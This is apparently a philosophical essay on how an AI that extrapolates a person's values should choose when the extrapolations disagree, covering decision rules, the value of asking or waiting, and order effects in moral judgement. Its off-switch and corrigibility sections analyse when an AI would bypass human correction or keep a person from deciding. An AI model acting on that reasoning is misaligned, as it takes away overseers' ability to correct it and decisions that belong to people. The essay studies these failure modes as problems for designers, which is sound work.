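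According to one reply, the principle that what is better for everyone is better overall also conflicts with Negative Dominance in some cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when everything is comparable. In one such lottery, everyone who might exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they exist, but the total wellbeing is certain to be negative. At least one of the two principles therefore has exceptions. Lederman adds that a simple ranking of outcomes may lead to a messy ranking of gambles. For example, we can easily say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, but people disagree about how to compare two bets at a casino.

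Tarsney and colleagues think that defenders of incomparability should usually reject Negative Dominance, and that this is especially natural for anyone who understands incomparability as indeterminacy between complete rankings. In the decision table, the default S is worth 50 on both extrapolations, and neither A+ nor B+ beats it on both. An even lottery between A+ and B+ is worth 51 on both, so the lottery is determinately better than S although neither prize is determinately better than S. But A+ is better than S on extrapolation 1, and B+ is better than S on extrapolation 2, so it is determinately true that one of the prizes is better than S, and indeterminate which.

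The same holds for any gambles that every sharpening ranks by expected value. If one gamble has a higher average than another, its best prize must be worth more than the other's worst. Negative Dominance is then true on every sharpening, and it fails only if we replace "better" with "determinately better". Lederman finds it reasonable to care about what is determinately better, but points out that many people who believe in incomplete preferences can't use this reply, because they think betterness itself is incomplete. Someone who holds that A+ and S are on a par, for example, thinks it is false that either is better. The dominance arguments are therefore a bigger problem for the third reading, and for theories of incomplete preferences in general, than for the indeterminacy reading.

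They also reveal odd patterns in the rules. If an AI can choose between S, A+ and B+, maximality lets it keep S. If the only alternative to S is the even lottery between A+ and B+, maximality forbids S, even though the lottery can only produce a prize that the AI was free to decline. Caprice forbids S in both cases, but permits it when the only alternative is A+ or when the only alternative is B+. Lederman finds this pattern implausible in a similar rule of Levi's, because it is hard to see why two options that the AI may decline separately should together rule out S. A defender of Caprice can answer that S beats A+ on extrapolation 2 and B+ on extrapolation 1, but is not the best option on either extrapolation when both A+ and B+ are available.

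## What can be gained by asking, waiting or reflecting?

Instead of choosing at once, an AI can sometimes look for more evidence, ask the person what she wants, or give her time to think. Any of these might reveal which extrapolation is the true one, on the uncertainty reading. On the indeterminacy reading, there is no true one to find, although the person might still make up her mind.

In the decision table, A is worth 100 on extrapolation 1 and 0 on extrapolation 2, B is the reverse, and M and S are worth 70 and 50 on both. Suppose that one extrapolation is true and that extrapolation 1 has a probability of 0.6. An AI that has to choose now should take M, which guarantees 70. If it could first learn which extrapolation is true, it would take A if it were extrapolation 1 and B if it were extrapolation 2, and the person would get 100 either way. The difference, 30, is the value of the information,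 and the AI should be willing to give up anything less than 30 to get it.

Imperfect evidence can also help. Suppose a test identifies the true extrapolation 80% of the time. A result pointing to extrapolation 1 raises its probability to about 0.86, so the AI takes A. The opposite result lowers it to about 0.27, so the AI takes B. The AI then chooses correctly 80% of the time, for an expected value of 80. If the test is right only 60% of the time, the probability moves to about 0.69 or 0.5. M is still the best option after either result, so the test changes neither the AI's choice nor its expected value.

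The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this holds in general. If e is the evidence and a is an option, then

$$E\big[\max_a E[U(a)\mid e]\big] \;\ge\; \max_a E[U(a)]$$

The left side is the expected value of choosing after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the expected value of choosing now. The left side can't be smaller, because someone who has seen the evidence can still make the choice they would have made without it.

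London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the conditions for Good's theorem, two of which may not hold here. The theorem can fail for agents whose probabilities are imprecise, so an AI that can only place extrapolation 1 between 0.4 and 0.8 loses the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states it is trying to learn about, but asking someone about her values may change them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people often form preferences while answering. For example, people view a medical treatment more favorably when researchers describe it by its survival rate than by the equivalent mortality rate. If H's view of population ethics depends on how the AI introduces the subject, the AI is partly measuring its own influence.

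If the spread is indeterminacy, an AI that gives up 5 points to search for the true extrapolation gains nothing and leaves the person 5 points worse off on both extrapolations. The AI may still have ordinary facts to learn, such as whether extrapolation 2 came from a fair procedure. If the procedure was unfair, only extrapolation 1 remains, and A is determinately best.

### A theorem about refining one's values

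Good's theorem concerns evidence about the world and takes the person's options and values as fixed. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart for someone who thinks harder about what her options involve and how much she values them. Suppose a woman values moving to the city at 60. If she thought about it, she would distinguish living in the centre from living in a suburb. She expects that one would be worth 80 and the other 40, but she doesn't yet know which, and without thinking she would be equally likely to end up in either. Moving without thinking is therefore worth 60 on average, but if she thinks first, she can choose the location worth 80.

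In general, an option A splits into two finer options worth u₁ and u₂, and q is the probability that A would have turned out the first way. London and Mohseni assume what they call the refinement reflection principle:

$$U_0(A) = E[q\,u_1 + (1-q)\,u_2]$$

The present value of A equals its expected value after refinement. A woman who expects the city to look worse once she has thought about it should already value it less. If there is also some chance that the two versions differ in value, then

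$$E[\max(u_1,u_2)] > U_0(A)$$

because the larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them. So refining the best available option has a positive expected value when thinking is free. When it isn't, and each round of thought brings less than the one before, she should stop once the expected gain falls below the cost. If successive rounds gain 20, 8 and 3 and each costs 5, she should think twice, for a net gain of 18.

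Asking, waiting or reflecting helps by giving a person finer-grained options to choose among. London and Mohseni set aside cases in which an experience transforms what someone cares about, and describe their subject as specifying more precisely the commitments she already has.

A defender of the indeterminacy reading can accept the reflection principle within each extrapolation, just as London and Mohseni apply it separately to each of several values that a person can't weigh against one another. Suppose that thinking about A reveals two equally likely versions. One is worth 105 on extrapolation 1 and 110 on extrapolation 2, and the other is worth 95 and −110. Their averages are 100 and 0, as the principle requires. But the first version beats B, M and S on both extrapolations, so the AI can choose it without favouring either one. For H, a closer look at a future of ten billion people with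 a wellbeing of 6 each might reveal a way to raise everyone to 9.5. That future would have higher total and average wellbeing than one with two billion people at 9. London and Mohseni prove only that there is some chance of finding such an option, provided that the person's expectations allow for one.

Without such an option, the gain can disappear. Suppose S splits into one version worth 60 on extrapolation 1 and 40 on extrapolation 2, and another worth 40 and 60. Each extrapolation now has a version worth 60, which is better than 50, but it is a different version on each and the AI can choose only one. If it chooses at random, the expected value on each extrapolation is still 50. The proof assumes that whoever refines an option will then take the best version, but here no version is best on both extrapolations. Alpha had the same problem when the broker paid her to wait, because waiting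 was best on each sharpening only on the assumption that she would later act on that sharpening.

The principle fails altogether on the indeterminacy reading if refinement means settling on one of the extrapolations. Suppose the person is equally likely to settle on either. The expected later value of A is then 50, so the principle requires A to be worth 50 now. On the uncertainty reading, that is the correct estimate if each extrapolation is equally likely to be right. On the indeterminacy reading, A is now worth 100 on one extrapolation and 0 on the other, and averaging these values to get 50 needs a separate justification.

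### Finding an answer or making one

A person with indeterminate values may still settle on one side if the AI waits. Suppose again that she is equally likely to settle on either extrapolation, and that the AI will then give her A or B accordingly. This plan is worth 100 by the values she will end up with, whichever they are. But by either of her present extrapolations, it is an even lottery between A and B, worth 50, whereas M would have been worth 70. If her values were determinate but unknown, these two ways of judging the plan would agree as long as reflection led her to her true values. Because her values are indeterminate, the case for waiting depends on whether the settled values have an authority that the present ones lack.

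A better reason for waiting than her later satisfaction is that the question is hers to settle. If her satisfaction were the only reason, the AI could do just as well by persuading her to love S, which she already has.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith comes close to this view. He argues that nobody can go on forever trying to approximate the self they would become, and that "you must actively create yourself", often now. In his view, hypothetical selves have only the authority a person chooses to give them. If he is right, H's hundred runs show what H might decide, but they can't make the decision for H.

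In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) distinguishes resolving a hard choice from picking an option. Wang's main example is Sartre's student, who has to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. He doesn't prefer either option and isn't indifferent between them. If he flips a coin, he can act but still has no preference. If he deliberates until he prefers one option, without learning any new facts, he has resolved the choice and remade himself in doing so. Wang thinks this gives the student's decision a weight that a coin flip would lack. Picking is fine for a choice between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

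Wang argues that AI agents can't yet resolve choices in this sense, because people set the framework within which an AI revises its objectives. Wang also doubts that we should want them to, since an AI that could revise its own objectives might drift away from ours, and some trade-offs may be for people alone to make. But if we ever want to hold an AI accountable for a hard choice, we may need it to have resolved the choice, because randomizing breaks the link between an agent's state and what it does. A simpler objection to an AI resolving a choice on H's behalf is that changing its own objectives would leave H as undecided as before. Williams's mind-making has the same defect when an AI uses it on someone else's behalf.

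How the person came to settle also matters. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which choosing tended to make people like what they had picked more and what they had turned down less. The effect is most common when someone's preferences start out weak or uncertain, as they do for a person with spread values. She may come to endorse whichever of A and B the AI gives her, so her later approval would be poor evidence that the AI chose well.

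Carlsmith considers a test that counts persuasion as illegitimate if it would have worked whatever its content. An orator who could convince you of anything fails this test. But so does the way people become attached to whatever hometown they grow up in, which few would call brainwashing. The test also misses cases like the novel that turns altruists into egoists, which works because of its content.

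These cases suggest how an AI should treat H, though they don't give an exact rule. An AI that has seen the hundred runs could get H to accept total utilitarianism by picking one of the 45 introductions that lead to it. H's agreement would then give the AI no new authority, because the AI would in effect have made the choice itself. But if H meets the subject independently and comes to a stable view, the AI should respect that view, even if another introduction would have led to a different one, because H now has a commitment that none of the simulations could supply. H's view has authority from then on, but it doesn't show that the simulated people who disagreed were mistaken, or that the AI was wrong to compromise before H had decided.

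### A robot that lets people switch it off

Some proposals for AI safety rely on the value of information to make an AI defer to people. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues describe a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the action's value to the person, with 0 for switching off. If she knows U, she will allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot should wait because

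$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],0)$$

Suppose the robot could replace S with A, and that B and M are unavailable. The person would gain 50 from this if extrapolation 1 is true and lose 50 if extrapolation 2 is true. If extrapolation 1 has a probability of 0.6, acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, she allows the action only when it helps, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30.

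This gain depends on the person knowing U. If she decides by flipping a coin, waiting is worth only 5, less than the 10 from acting. If she is right with probability r, whichever extrapolation is true, waiting is worth 50r − 20, which is better than acting only when r is above 0.6. If the robot's confidence in extrapolation 1 rises to 0.9, she has to be right more than 90% of the time for waiting to be better. A robot that is certain it should act has a reason to bypass anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result in some cases, such as a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where they think it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch.

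If the spread is indeterminacy, the person has no hidden value of U to report. Replacing S with A gains her 50 on extrapolation 1 and loses her 50 on extrapolation 2, and she may know this as well as the robot does. If she picks at random, waiting is worth 25 on the first and −25 on the second. Acting is better than waiting on the first, and switching off is better on the second, so under Caprice the robot may not wait. The robot might still have to wait because the decision is hers, but that reason doesn't come from the inequality.

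### When the person can't rank the options

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the model to people who can't rank every pair of options. The robot learns about a person from choices she reports. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons, a robot that relied on a single best estimate of her utility never deferred to her, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

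They also consider a person with several utility functions, so that each option has a list of values, like a row in the decision table. One option dominates another if it is better on every value in the list. They prove that if the person judges without error, waiting for her decision is never dominated, whether or not the robot is unsure of her utilities.

This result is weaker than the original. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the same three researchers assume that the person keeps the current situation unless the new option is better. If "better" means better on every utility function, this amounts to requiring unanimity. Suppose the robot wants to replace S with A. She will refuse, so waiting leads to 50 on both extrapolations, while acting leads to 100 on one and 0 on the other. Neither choice dominates, so the theorem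 allows the robot either to wait or to go ahead with A. Benavoli and colleagues say that an undecided robot takes no action, but that is an additional rule, and other rules, such as Caprice, would allow A.

Waiting has a clear advantage when the person knows something that matters on every extrapolation. Suppose a new option is equally likely to be M, worth 70 on both extrapolations, or a failure, worth 30 on both, and only she can tell which. If the robot takes the option without waiting, the expected value is 50 on both, the same as keeping S. If it waits, she accepts M or rejects the failure and keeps S, so the expected value is 60 on both. Waiting helps because she knows a fact that the robot doesn't, and it helps even though her values are indeterminate.

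Developers often train language models on comparisons in which a person must say which of two answers is better, even if she can't rank them. Benavoli and colleagues model such a person as combining her two utility functions with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. She will sometimes reverse herself, although she has made no mistake about either value. To the robot, these reversals look like error, especially where her values conflict. A robot that is sure of her utilities will then see a reason not to defer to her. The robot may mistake indeterminate values for poor judgement and trust her least on the questions that she has most claim to settle herself. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest letting her answer that the options are incomparable, which removes the problem.

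### Wei Dai's question

An AI that defers only because it is unsure may stop deferring once it becomes sure. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, raised a related worry about Armstrong's proposal for avoiding Goodhart's curse, the tendency of a powerful optimizer to seek out the cases where its measure of value is wrong. Armstrong suggested that an AI should properly account for all of our uncertainty about our values, including uncertainty about whether it had done so. Dai asked what would be left once the AI had resolved this uncertainty. He thought corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, had the same problem. Armstrong answered that fuzziness would be left, because it is an ambiguity that no further knowledge resolves.

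This answers the worry about extremes well, because an AI that gives H's three theories weights of 45, 15 and 40 will keep giving weight to all three however much it learns. But the weights don't give the AI a reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can never learn more about its objective behaves exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible objectives. A weighted sum of theories is itself a single utility function, so an AI that maximizes it has no reason to ask permission. One reader of Armstrong's reply made a similar point, that fuzziness can't substitute for uncertainty when an AI is modelling a person.

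The AI could even have a reason to keep the person from making up her mind. If it gives the two extrapolations equal weight, M is worth 70, while letting her settle and then following her decision is worth 50. Builders therefore can't rely on indeterminacy to produce deference, as uncertainty sometimes does. If they want her decision to count, they must include that in the AI's objective or constrain the AI directly.

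### Leaving options open

In 2004, Yudkowsky advised leaving humanity's options open. He also advised having a young AI call a programmer or shut down safely, rather than guess, when spread and muddle become too great. The uncertainty and indeterminacy readings support such policies for different reasons.

| Kind of waiting | If the spread is ignorance | If the spread is indeterminacy |
|---|---|---|
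| Gathering evidence | Can reveal the true extrapolation | Can only reveal which extrapolations are admissible, or other facts |
| Asking the person | Helps if she knows more than the AI | Makes sense if the decision is hers |
| Giving her time to reflect | Helps if reflection tends towards her true values | Lets her make an answer |
| Calling a programmer | Helps if the programmer knows more | Passes the choice to someone who may have no better claim to make it |
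| Keeping options open | Allows the AI to use what it learns later | Allows the person to act on what she decides later |

"Don't guess" fits the uncertainty reading most naturally, since a guess is an attempt to find the true answer. If nothing makes either extrapolation true, an AI that picks A is deciding for the person, not guessing wrongly. Stopping can also leave the person worse off on both readings. If shutting down leaves her with S when the AI could safely have provided M, she loses 20 on both extrapolations.

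Kanwal and Tran propose a more gradual policy. When an AI's estimates of a person's preferences are uncertain, internally conflicted or unstable, it should prioritize preserving her future options, increasingly so as its confidence falls. They base this on empowerment, a measure of how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. They also want the AI to avoid narrowing what she may come to believe or value. Unlike Yudkowsky's rule for a young AI, which interrupts the AI's work, this policy lets it keep helping while avoiding commitments that would be hard to undo.

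The value of waiting differs across their three conditions. Suppose the AI can take M now for good, or keep A and B available for a year at a loss of 10. If its estimate is uncertain and the year will reveal the person's true values, waiting is worth 90 and M is worth 70. If her values are conflicted and she has an even chance of settling either way, waiting is worth 90 by her later values but only 40 by either present extrapolation. To justify waiting, the AI then needs to believe that the decision is hers. If her preferences are unstable and she will keep switching between two views, another year may not settle the question, and the AI could keep taking the loss indefinitely to hold her options open.

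Kanwal and Tran also limit how far an AI may shift someone's preferences, compared with what would have happened under a baseline policy, such as teaching by a human tutor. This helps to separate a person's own settlement from one that the AI produced. But their measure compares her average preferences under the two policies, so it could miss the change to watch for in someone with indeterminate values. If an AI were equally likely to make an undecided person a firm supporter of either side, her average preferences could stay the same.

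Some choices leave no time to ask, wait or reflect. Wang observes that a self-driving car might face many hard choices about risk, and that handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of the car. People can deliberate and settle some of the trade-offs in advance, but the car has to decide the rest without them.

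## How can one tell which reading fits a case, and act when unsure?

When a person's extrapolated values disagree, an AI has a reason to search for her true values if the disagreement reflects ignorance, but not if it reflects indeterminacy. Its builders need a way to tell which it is. They could watch whether the disagreement shrinks as she learns and reflects, whether a small improvement to one option settles it, and how she reacts when told that she might have reached a different answer. Each gives some evidence, but none is conclusive.

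Suppose the AI lets H's hundred simulated runs continue for ten years instead of stopping after a first introduction to population ethics. If one theory is H's true view and reflection tends to lead there, the 45-15-40 split should become more lopsided, perhaps 90-2-8. If H's values are indeterminate, there is less reason to expect this. But reflection might be unable to reach a true view, as some moral realists think, and then the split could last even though it reflects ignorance. The runs could also converge when there is no true view, for instance because one theory is easier to defend in conversation. Each run's confidence is therefore useful evidence alongside the overall split. If the simulated people become more and more certain but still disagree, either many of them are confidently wrong or they are deciding on a view instead of discovering one.

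Small improvements are a less useful test, because staying torn after one mainly rules out a tie. But they can show what kind of ignorance someone might have. In the decision table, A is worth 100 on extrapolation 1 and 0 on extrapolation 2, and B is the reverse. If a woman gives each extrapolation a probability of exactly 0.5, both options have an expected value of 50. Adding 1 to A on both extrapolations raises its expected value to 51, so she should now choose A. If she is still torn, she isn't averaging with exact probabilities. She might be ignorant in a vaguer way, for example if she can only place the probability of extrapolation 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, or there may be no fact for her to be ignorant of.

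Her reaction to a different answer may also be misleading, because it shows only whether she believes the question has an answer, and she could be wrong about that. Suppose H has accepted total utilitarianism and the AI reveals that other fair introductions led to average utilitarianism. H should look for a mistake and perhaps become less confident if H thinks there is a right answer, but can shrug otherwise. Yet people also shrug at questions that have answers, such as whether the number of leaves on a tree is even, and Alpha agonizes over a question that has none. Accepting a correction is evidence only if the facts stay the same, because both readings recommend changing one's mind on learning that an introduction contained a false claim.

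### Order effects among philosophers

Experiments on moral judgement suggest that variation like H's is common. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can save the five only by pushing a man into its path. People who see Switch first tend to approve of diverting the boxcar but still condemn pushing the man. People who see Push first usually condemn pushing, and then judge Switch more harshly than those who saw Switch first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups.

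The order also seemed to affect which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect, which would explain why pushing is worse than switching. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch before Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When the experimenters also varied the order of two cases about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among people with a philosophy PhD and a background in ethics, they were 62% and 29%. All the philosophers had read all the cases before they were asked about the doctrine, so the groups differed only in the order of the cases.

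In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* tested whether more thought would reduce the order effect in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. The experimenters asked half of them to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. This raised the median time on the first moral case from 49 to 98 seconds, but didn't detectably reduce the effect. Overall, 24% of participants who saw Switch first rated Push and Switch as equally bad or good, compared with 45% of those who saw Push first. Because the order was random, at least a fifth of participants would probably have judged the comparison differently in the other order. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who claimed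 expertise on these cases or said they already had stable opinions. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later work has confirmed such effects among philosophers.

The same experiment tested two descriptions of one choice. In one scenario, 800 people will die of a disease unless someone acts. The safe programme saves 200, and the risky one has a 1 in 4 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The risky programme was chosen by 32% of philosophers whose first scenario of this kind described the options by how many people would be saved, and by 79% of those whose first scenario described them by how many would die. If the descriptions are equivalent, a fair idealization should lead a person to the same answer under both. But that requirement doesn't determine which programme she would choose, or whether there is a fact about it.

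These results suggest that treating any one of H's first impressions as H's true view would be unwise. They are weaker evidence about whether H's disagreement would last, because a minute or two of extra thought is far from an idealization in which someone sees the cases in every order, learns about the effect and thinks for years. When a reader asked Schwitzgebel what would happen if philosophers learned about the effect first, he replied that he didn't know. He said the effect might weaken, but it might also grow if people tried harder to be consistent with their first answer. He added that even stable answers might be wrong.

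The evidence that order affects which principles people endorse is also weaker than the evidence that it affects their judgments about cases. This matters because H's runs end in theories. In the 2015 experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, so the earlier difference did not reappear.

### Unsure about a small gamble

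In moral cases, people can doubt which principles are true. Gambles for a few pounds with known odds leave much less to discover, but people are often unsure about those too. In *On preference imprecision*, Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015) analysed the answers of 79 people who compared lotteries with sums of money. One lottery gave a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17. For each sum from £17 to £35, in steps of 50p, participants marked whether they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. Someone who was sure they preferred the lottery up to £23 and the money from £27 would be unsure from £23.50 to £26.50.

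Across 33 lotteries, an average of 87% of participants reported a range like this. In one series of lotteries, the ranges stayed at about a quarter of the gap between the two prizes as that gap grew, and in others they narrowed as the result became more certain. People with wider ranges also changed their valuations more when they saw a lottery again. These patterns make it less likely that participants were inventing ranges to please the experimenters, although nobody paid them to report the ranges accurately.

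The ranges did not shrink with practice. Participants saw 14 of the lotteries a second time, after other tasks. The average range grew for seven of these and shrank for the other seven, and the overall change was about 0.5%. This looks like the persistence that the indeterminacy reading predicts, but participants received no new information, and seeing a question again within a 90-minute session is not the same as reflecting on it. The wording "I'm not sure about my preference" doesn't settle the matter either, because someone with a hidden preference would say the same thing, and the tables had no column for saying that there was none.

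Some people respond to hard choices by deliberately varying their answers. Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, describe a 2017 experiment in which Agranov and Ortoleva told people in advance that they would face the same choice three times in a row. Even so, 71% of them chose different options. In 2019, Cettolin and Riedl looked for incomplete preferences by adding a third option, letting chance decide. Shi and colleagues think this may miss some people, since anyone who wants to randomize can do so mentally and then name an option.

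Their own experiment therefore charged people for choosing. One bet gave a 70% chance of ¥24, and another gave a 25% chance of ¥80. Participants compared each bet with a series of sure payments. Each time, they could pay ¥0.10 to choose the bet or the payment themselves, or let a computer choose for free. The payments for which someone used the computer form a range like the one Cubitt and colleagues measured, but with money at stake. Most participants randomized knowingly. Shi and colleagues also mention a 2021 study by Bouacida, who paid people for keeping additional options open and then drew one of those options at random.

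These methods show a lack of clear preference more directly than a single choice does, but they don't show what causes it. Shi and colleagues consider incomplete preferences, imprecise preferences, and hedging by people who are uncertain what they prefer. The last fits the uncertainty reading. The fee could also attract people whose preferences are clear but weak. For example, someone who values the bet at ¥0.15 more than the payment loses only ¥0.075 on average by letting the computer choose, which is less than the fee.

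Extending the results to idealized preferences is harder still. A person can have no clear preference today and a definite one after reflection, as each simulated H does. Shi and colleagues also found that the pattern of random choice depended on whether people chose between the two bets directly or valued each one separately. An AI that began from such answers would therefore have to decide which way of asking was fair before it could extrapolate. The experiments do suggest that it is risky to assume a person must have a complete ranking whenever she knows the facts.

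### What choices leave out

Wang argues that we can't tell from choice data alone which reading fits. Someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona might already prefer Lisbon, might have picked it arbitrarily, or might have deliberated until she came to prefer it. Her choice looks the same in each case. Counting how often she picks each city doesn't help, because an even split could come from incommensurability, indifference or uncertainty.

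Wang calls the resulting difficulty for AI agents the identification problem. Many agents combine several objectives into one weighted score, so they always rank one option above another or treat the two as equal. Others list every option that no alternative beats on all objectives, but this doesn't identify hard choices either. For example, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake could both be on such a list, because only the second provides cake, but nobody would find that choice hard. Two baskets of fruit could also both be on the list whether the shopper was indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

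Wang explores a solution that uses an ensemble, a group of scoring models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers an option only if every model scores it higher, and it is indifferent only if every model scores the options equally. Otherwise, it classifies the choice as hard. Suppose Lisbon scores 10 for cost and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 9. One model gives cost a weight of 0.45 and architecture 0.55, and the other reverses those weights. The first model scores Barcelona higher and the second scores Lisbon higher, so the agent classifies the choice as hard.

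| Option | Cost weighted 0.45 | Cost weighted 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Barcelona | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Slightly cheaper Lisbon (cost score 10.5) | 6.925 | 7.575 |
| Much cheaper Lisbon (cost score 12) | 7.6 | 8.4 |

The models rank the original cities differently, and still do when Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper. When Lisbon becomes much cheaper, both rank it first. The ensemble therefore reproduces the small-improvement pattern.

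However, the same two models could represent an agent that believes one of the weights is correct but doesn't know which. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimization, an engineering method for uncertain weights, partly because robust optimization assumes there is a correct set of weights and the ensemble doesn't. The agent can't discover this difference by running the models, because it lies in what the builders assume. An ensemble can detect that a choice is hard once someone has decided which weights are permissible, but that decision is most of the original problem. More data might help a little. If the models disagree because they are based on too few of the person's choices, adding more choices should bring them together, but this is the test of shrinking disagreement again and has the same weaknesses.

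We could also ask people directly whether two options are equal or incomparable. Wang doubts this would work on a large scale, because respondents would need to distinguish incomparability from indifference and uncertainty, and a few experts who can do so would not be a representative sample. An AI that serves one person has more time to explain these distinctions to her, but she may still not know which description fits.

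A language model can go wrong at an earlier stage, by failing to notice that the information it has leaves a question open. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Xiyuan Wang, August 2026) reports tests of four models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The paper uses "indeterminacy" more broadly than philosophers usually do, to cover both questions that the stated preferences don't answer and problems with no solution, such as a market in which no way of pairing people up is stable in a demanding sense. Neither requires anyone's values to be indeterminate.

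For example, suppose all we know is that someone ranks four items in the order a, b, c, d. She might have a definite but unrecorded preference between getting a and d together and getting b and c together, or she might have none. Either way, the right answer is that the ranking doesn't settle whether she prefers one pair to the other.

The models rarely gave that answer. In one test with a complete ranking of 50 items, GPT-5.2 gave it for 17% of the comparisons that the ranking left open, and the other three models never did. All four were always right on comparisons that the ranking settled. When they were wrong, they nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. They did this even when that bundle had only one item and the other had about 20.

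Giving a model a way to say "unknown" can cause the opposite error, where it says "unknown" even though the answer is settled. In another test, the models saw a list of pairwise preferences and had to say whether one item ranked above another. With "not enough information to decide" as an option, all four did almost perfectly on pairs that the list left open. But on a set of pairs that the list settled through a chain of comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 33%. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may perform differently. Still, builders who want an AI to report unsettled values should also test it on settled ones.

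### When a case may be partly both

An AI may also face ignorance and indeterminacy in the same case. Suppose it hasn't finished simulating a person's reflection. There is a 0.5 chance that all her reflection ends at extrapolation 1, and a 0.5 chance that her values are indeterminate between extrapolations 1 and 2. On the sharpening that favours extrapolation 1, she has those values whatever the simulations show, so A is worth 100. On the sharpening that favours extrapolation 2, she has an even chance of having either set of values, so A is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. The compromise M is worth 70 and the default S is worth 50 in every case.

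| Option | Sharpening 1 | Sharpening 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 50 |
| M | 70 | 70 |
| S | 50 | 50 |

Caprice permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening. It now permits A and M but not B, whereas in the original table it permitted A and B but not M. The compromise, M, is permissible here because on sharpening 2 there is a chance that reflection ends at extrapolation 1, which gives the AI a reason to hedge.

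If q is the chance that all reflection ends at extrapolation 1, then A is worth 100q and B is worth 100(1 − q) on sharpening 2. M is best on that sharpening when q is between 0.3 and 0.7. When q is below 0.3, Caprice permits either A or B, as it does when the spread is purely indeterminate. When q is above 0.7, A is best on both sharpenings, so the AI must choose it.

Finishing the simulations would also help. If they showed that all reflection ends at extrapolation 1, the AI could take A and get 100. If they showed indeterminacy, it could take M and get 70. The average is 85 on both sharpenings, 15 more than taking M at once. If the AI would instead respond to indeterminacy by choosing between A and B at random, the average is 75, which is still better than taking M at once. So someone can have a good reason to investigate even if they know that part of a spread may be indeterminate.

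One can also be unsure which reading is correct. Let r be the probability that the spread is ignorance, with both extrapolations equally likely to be true, and let 1 − r be the probability that it is indeterminacy. On sharpening 1, A is worth 50r + 100(1 − r) = 100 − 50r, and B is worth the same on sharpening 2. M is worth 70 on both, so Caprice forbids M when r is below 0.6 and requires it when r is above 0.6.

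This is an uncomfortable result for Caprice, because nobody can estimate r precisely, and revising the estimate from 0.59 to 0.61 would change the compromise from forbidden to compulsory. Maximality, which forbids an option only if some alternative is better on every sharpening, permits M at any value of r. It may itself be indeterminate which reading is right. In that case, we can add a sharpening on which the spread is ignorance, with A and B each worth 50 and M worth 70. Caprice then permits all three.

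### Which mistake costs more?

Suppose the spread comes from ignorance and extrapolation 1 is 90% likely to be true. A has an expected value of 90, M has 70 and B has 10. An AI that mistakes this for indeterminacy and follows Caprice could pick B, giving up 80 in expected value. If it chose between A and B at random, it would give up 40. It would also see no reason to look for the true extrapolation, although finding it would guarantee 100.

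If the spread is really indeterminacy and the AI mistakes 90 runs out of 100 for a 90% probability, it picks A, which Caprice would have allowed anyway. If the runs are evenly divided, it picks M, which is 30 worse than the best option on each extrapolation. That is a mistake only if Williams is right to forbid such compromises. More generally, an AI that gives every extrapolation some weight and maximizes the average never picks an option that another option beats on every extrapolation. So in this table, treating indeterminacy as ignorance is a less serious mistake than the reverse.

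But the table uses a common scale and small numbers. A 1 in 1,000 probability of total utilitarianism was enough to settle the earlier choice between a trillion people and a billion happier ones. If H's spread is indeterminate, there is no true view for that probability to be about, and the AI would be choosing for H by whichever theory has the largest numbers. Caprice and maximality avoid this because they compare options only within each theory.

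Besides affecting the choice itself, treating indeterminacy as ignorance leads the AI to search for an answer that doesn't exist and to defer less to the person. If the AI tells H that H is probably a total utilitarian, H may come to agree, which would seem to confirm a claim that had no basis when the AI made it. Treating ignorance as indeterminacy can influence H too. Someone who hears that a question about her values has no answer may stop thinking about it, and never reach a view that nearly every way of reflecting would have led her to.

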